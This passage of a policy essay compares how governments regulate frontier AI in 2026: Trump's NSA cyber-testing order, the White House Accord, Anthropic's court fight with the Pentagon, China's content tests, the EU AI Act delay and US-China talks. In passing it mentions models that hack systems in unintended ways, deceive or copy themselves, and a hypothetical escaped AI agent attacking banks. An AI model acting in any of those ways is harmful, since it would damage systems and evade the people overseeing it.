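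Trump became more interested in testing after Claude Mythos showed how well a model could break into computers. On May 21, 2026, he was due to sign an order that would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. He said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Sheehan 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

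On June 2 Trump signed a narrower order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The main role went to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones. The scheme has four parts:

1. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber skills and a threshold for the most capable ones.
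2. The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and officials choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Companies can decline to take part. Trump also ruled out interpreting the order as creating mandatory licensing or advance approval. The Hoover Institution, an American research institute, quotes him as saying the earlier version "could've been a blocker".

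A 90-day hold on every new model would have equalled a third to a half of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks described that month, and a 30-day hold equals a ninth to a sixth. Either would delay only the release, and a developer could run its final tests during the hold. But the public may wait longer than 30 days, because the trusted partners get their turn after the government does.

The order covers less than one would expect from the explanation. It includes no tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons and doesn't address alignment, although officials could study both through CAISI. Its other provisions mostly protect computers. Trump gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and he told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.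 These measures hardly burden frontier developers.

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), call the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. CAISI was already doing such testing, so the classified standard and the NSA's authority over it are the newer parts. Secrecy makes the tests harder to train for, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The NSA also has interests of its own, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. Jen Roberts predicts that the United States will gain an offensive advantage, in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of expert reactions by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues. If she is right, the same review could protect American hospitals and help American spies, which would make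 it easy for a president to support even if he thought most safety rules were a mistake.

### The White House Accord

Four months later Trump accepted a broader list of dangers, though again without compulsion. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the four layers of controls and audits that each company promised:

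- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the same things.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

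The first promise clearly responds to that summer's incidents, and it goes beyond the June order by including alignment. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they have not agreed on a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and perhaps an easier test than its competitors face. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but the law sets accounting standards and punishes companies that break them.

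Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord has no penalties and, as Gan notes, no limit on speed. Its four layers don't restrict what customers may do with a model. The auditor's reports go to the board, and the company doesn't have to publish them, even though the signatories say the arrangement will give the public confidence.

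This matches the proposed explanation almost perfectly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because six companies had to agree to the text, which may reflect what they would accept more than what the government wanted. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later. If Congress did so and kept the list of dangers but added no limit on speed, that would be better evidence of the government's preferences.

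### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Four days before Anthropic made its promises at the White House, a federal appeals court let the Pentagon treat the company as a national security risk. That dispute, over limits on military use, is the clearest case so far of a developer's safety rules conflicting with a government's view of the national interest.

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use for all lawful purposes, the same condition Hegseth's memorandum imposed on new AI contracts that month.

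The two sides disagreed less about the uses themselves than about who should decide on them. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But the department did not want a supplier to decide, and Trump said he would never let the company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". Amodei replied that the military should make operational decisions and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also thought today's models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

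The government went much further than ending the contract and buying from somebody else. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that officials had traditionally kept for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Hegseth had also tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

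Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A California judge blocked the measures challenged in her court in March, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI while the country was at war with Iran.

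The final rulings also reached opposite results. The California judge set aside the first designation on August 27. She called the government's written justification "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith does not fit that description.

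On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation 2-1. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. He also found that the government had acted because of the contract dispute, not to punish Anthropic for its public statements about safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that officials could now blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions they disliked.

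Her warning matters for other safety measures too. Developers use much the same training to make models refuse to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under the majority's reading, that training would also seem to count as manipulation, and a company would depend on officials choosing not to object.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

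A wish for control explains the government's actions better than a wish for speed does, although its resistance to a limit on use appears to fit the proposed explanation. If Parnell was sincere, the limits ruled out nothing the department wanted to do. The department also gave up a model that already worked on its classified networks, on the eve of a war, even though Hegseth had told commanders that speed wins. A wish for control similarly helped to explain Kennedy's support for locks on nuclear weapons.

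The department's wish for control is partly reasonable. An army that buys models from five companies, each with its own forbidden uses, may find that one of them refuses a task in the middle of an operation, under rules no elected official chose. But a promise not to spy on Americans is worth more when somebody other than the government can enforce it, and that limit barely affects the country's competitiveness. The limit on autonomous weapons might help the armed forces if Amodei is right about reliability, but deprive them of an advantage if he is wrong or if his view soon becomes outdated.

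### China's rules and what they test for

China's government has kept control of AI by regulating the content that models produce for the public. It began in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms, then added rules on deepfakes, and in 2023 regulated generative AI. Developers must register and test a model before offering it to the Chinese public.

Sheehan writes that companies ask each model thousands of questions on subjects such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination, and that at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A 2024 technical standard also requires at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, with a refusal rate of at least 95 percent. Developers must also screen their training data.

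The Chinese standard lists 31 risks, from challenges to socialist values to discrimination and privacy violations. These are not the risks that worry Amodei or the NSA. The committee that wrote the standard urged developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these. Later official guidance discusses loss of control at more length but isn't binding. Sheehan also sees new safeguards for AI agents emerging, so the difference in priorities may shrink.

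The 2023 regulation commits the state to giving "equal weight" to development and security. Chinese officials use the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, and the Communist Party takes it to include the security of its own rule. If political control counts as security, China's censorship tests fit the explanation very well. But China also has strict rules on companion chatbots and requires labels on AI-generated content. These rules restrict how companies may use AI and seem to address psychological harm and fraud more than national security, so they count against the explanation.

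China's early AI rules slowed some releases, but Sheehan argues that the country largely caught up with the United States anyway. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, unveiled its chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. Other companies waited months for approval or gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. Sheehan credits China's progress to capital, talent and computing power far more than to policy, and he does not claim that the rules helped.

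His evidence supports the modest claim that a country can regulate AI heavily and still build competitive models. It cannot show how far China would have got without the rules. Chinese laboratories were learning from American models throughout, which may have partly hidden how much the rules slowed them, and they still trail the best American models. China's market also protected its companies from some of the rules' effects, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there and Baidu's customers could not simply move to an American competitor during the wait.

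China's rules also exempt much AI development. They apply to services for the public, so a company that trains a model for research or for use inside a factory doesn't have to register it. A rule that delays a chatbot by five months but lets its developer train the next model at full speed is closer to a release delay than to a limit on the speed of development. The companies that moved into industrial applications may even have suited the government, which wanted AI in factories. China's record is therefore useful evidence against the claim that compulsory testing must make a country fall behind, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of limiting the speed of development.

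Sheehan thinks China's way of regulating has also kept the burden down. Its officials passed narrow rules quickly, left many details to technical standards, and met the companies often enough to learn how the technology worked. He considers CAISI's technical staff the closest American equivalent and wants the government to expand that kind of work. American companies would probably find a compulsory test easier to tolerate if people who had already tested several models designed it.

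### Europe postpones its rules for high-risk uses

Unlike China, the European Union passed a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act of 2024, but then delayed a large part of it. The law's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or helps run a power grid. For these uses, companies must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and let people oversee the system.

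The duties for most of these uses were due to begin in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the change became law in July 2026, moving the start to December 2, 2027. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, gets an extra year, until August 2, 2028.

Competitiveness was one reason. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe had only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies and partly blamed complicated rules. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission estimated that its wider package of digital reforms could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

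The other reason was that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards companies would use to comply, and some countries had not yet chosen a regulator. Even a government unconcerned with competitiveness might have postponed the duties, since it makes little sense to fine a hospital for failing to meet a standard that does not exist. If politicians ask for another delay once the standards are ready, that will be clearer evidence of a competitive motive.

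The companies had also asked the EU to postpone its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the rules began to apply in August 2025. They require developers of the most powerful models to protect their model weights and to assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The EU thus delayed its rules on how AI is used but kept those most closely related to security on schedule.

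Cost explains the pattern about as well. Nearly all the companies that build the most powerful models are American or Chinese, so regulating them costs Europe little. The high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers, where Scott Alexander would expect regulation to do the most damage. But Europeans also have to wait longer for protection from faulty systems that wrongly refuse them jobs or loans.

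Europe still accepted some limits on use. The law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban does little for national security, but few voters oppose it and no European industry depends on those images. Politicians may keep a limit on use when it is popular and does little harm to industry, whether or not it affects security.

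### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been even more selective about what they will discuss with each other. At a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. No second round was publicly known to have taken place. In November that year, Biden and Xi did agree that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this didn't require either of them to give up anything he wanted.

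Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue after their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Fears of a catastrophe had pushed AI to the top of their agenda by the time they met again in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which, like Bessent's proposal for incident alerts, concerns dangers that could cross borders. The Shenzhen summit in November produced no limit on how fast either country would develop AI.

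A shared interest in security explains the choice of subjects quite well. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and attacked American banks, an alert could help both governments without slowing AI development in either country.

A government's willingness to talk about a danger only partly indicates what it would accept at home. Neither Trump's order nor China's registration rules came out of the talks, which fits Sheehan's idea of "AI safety in parallel".
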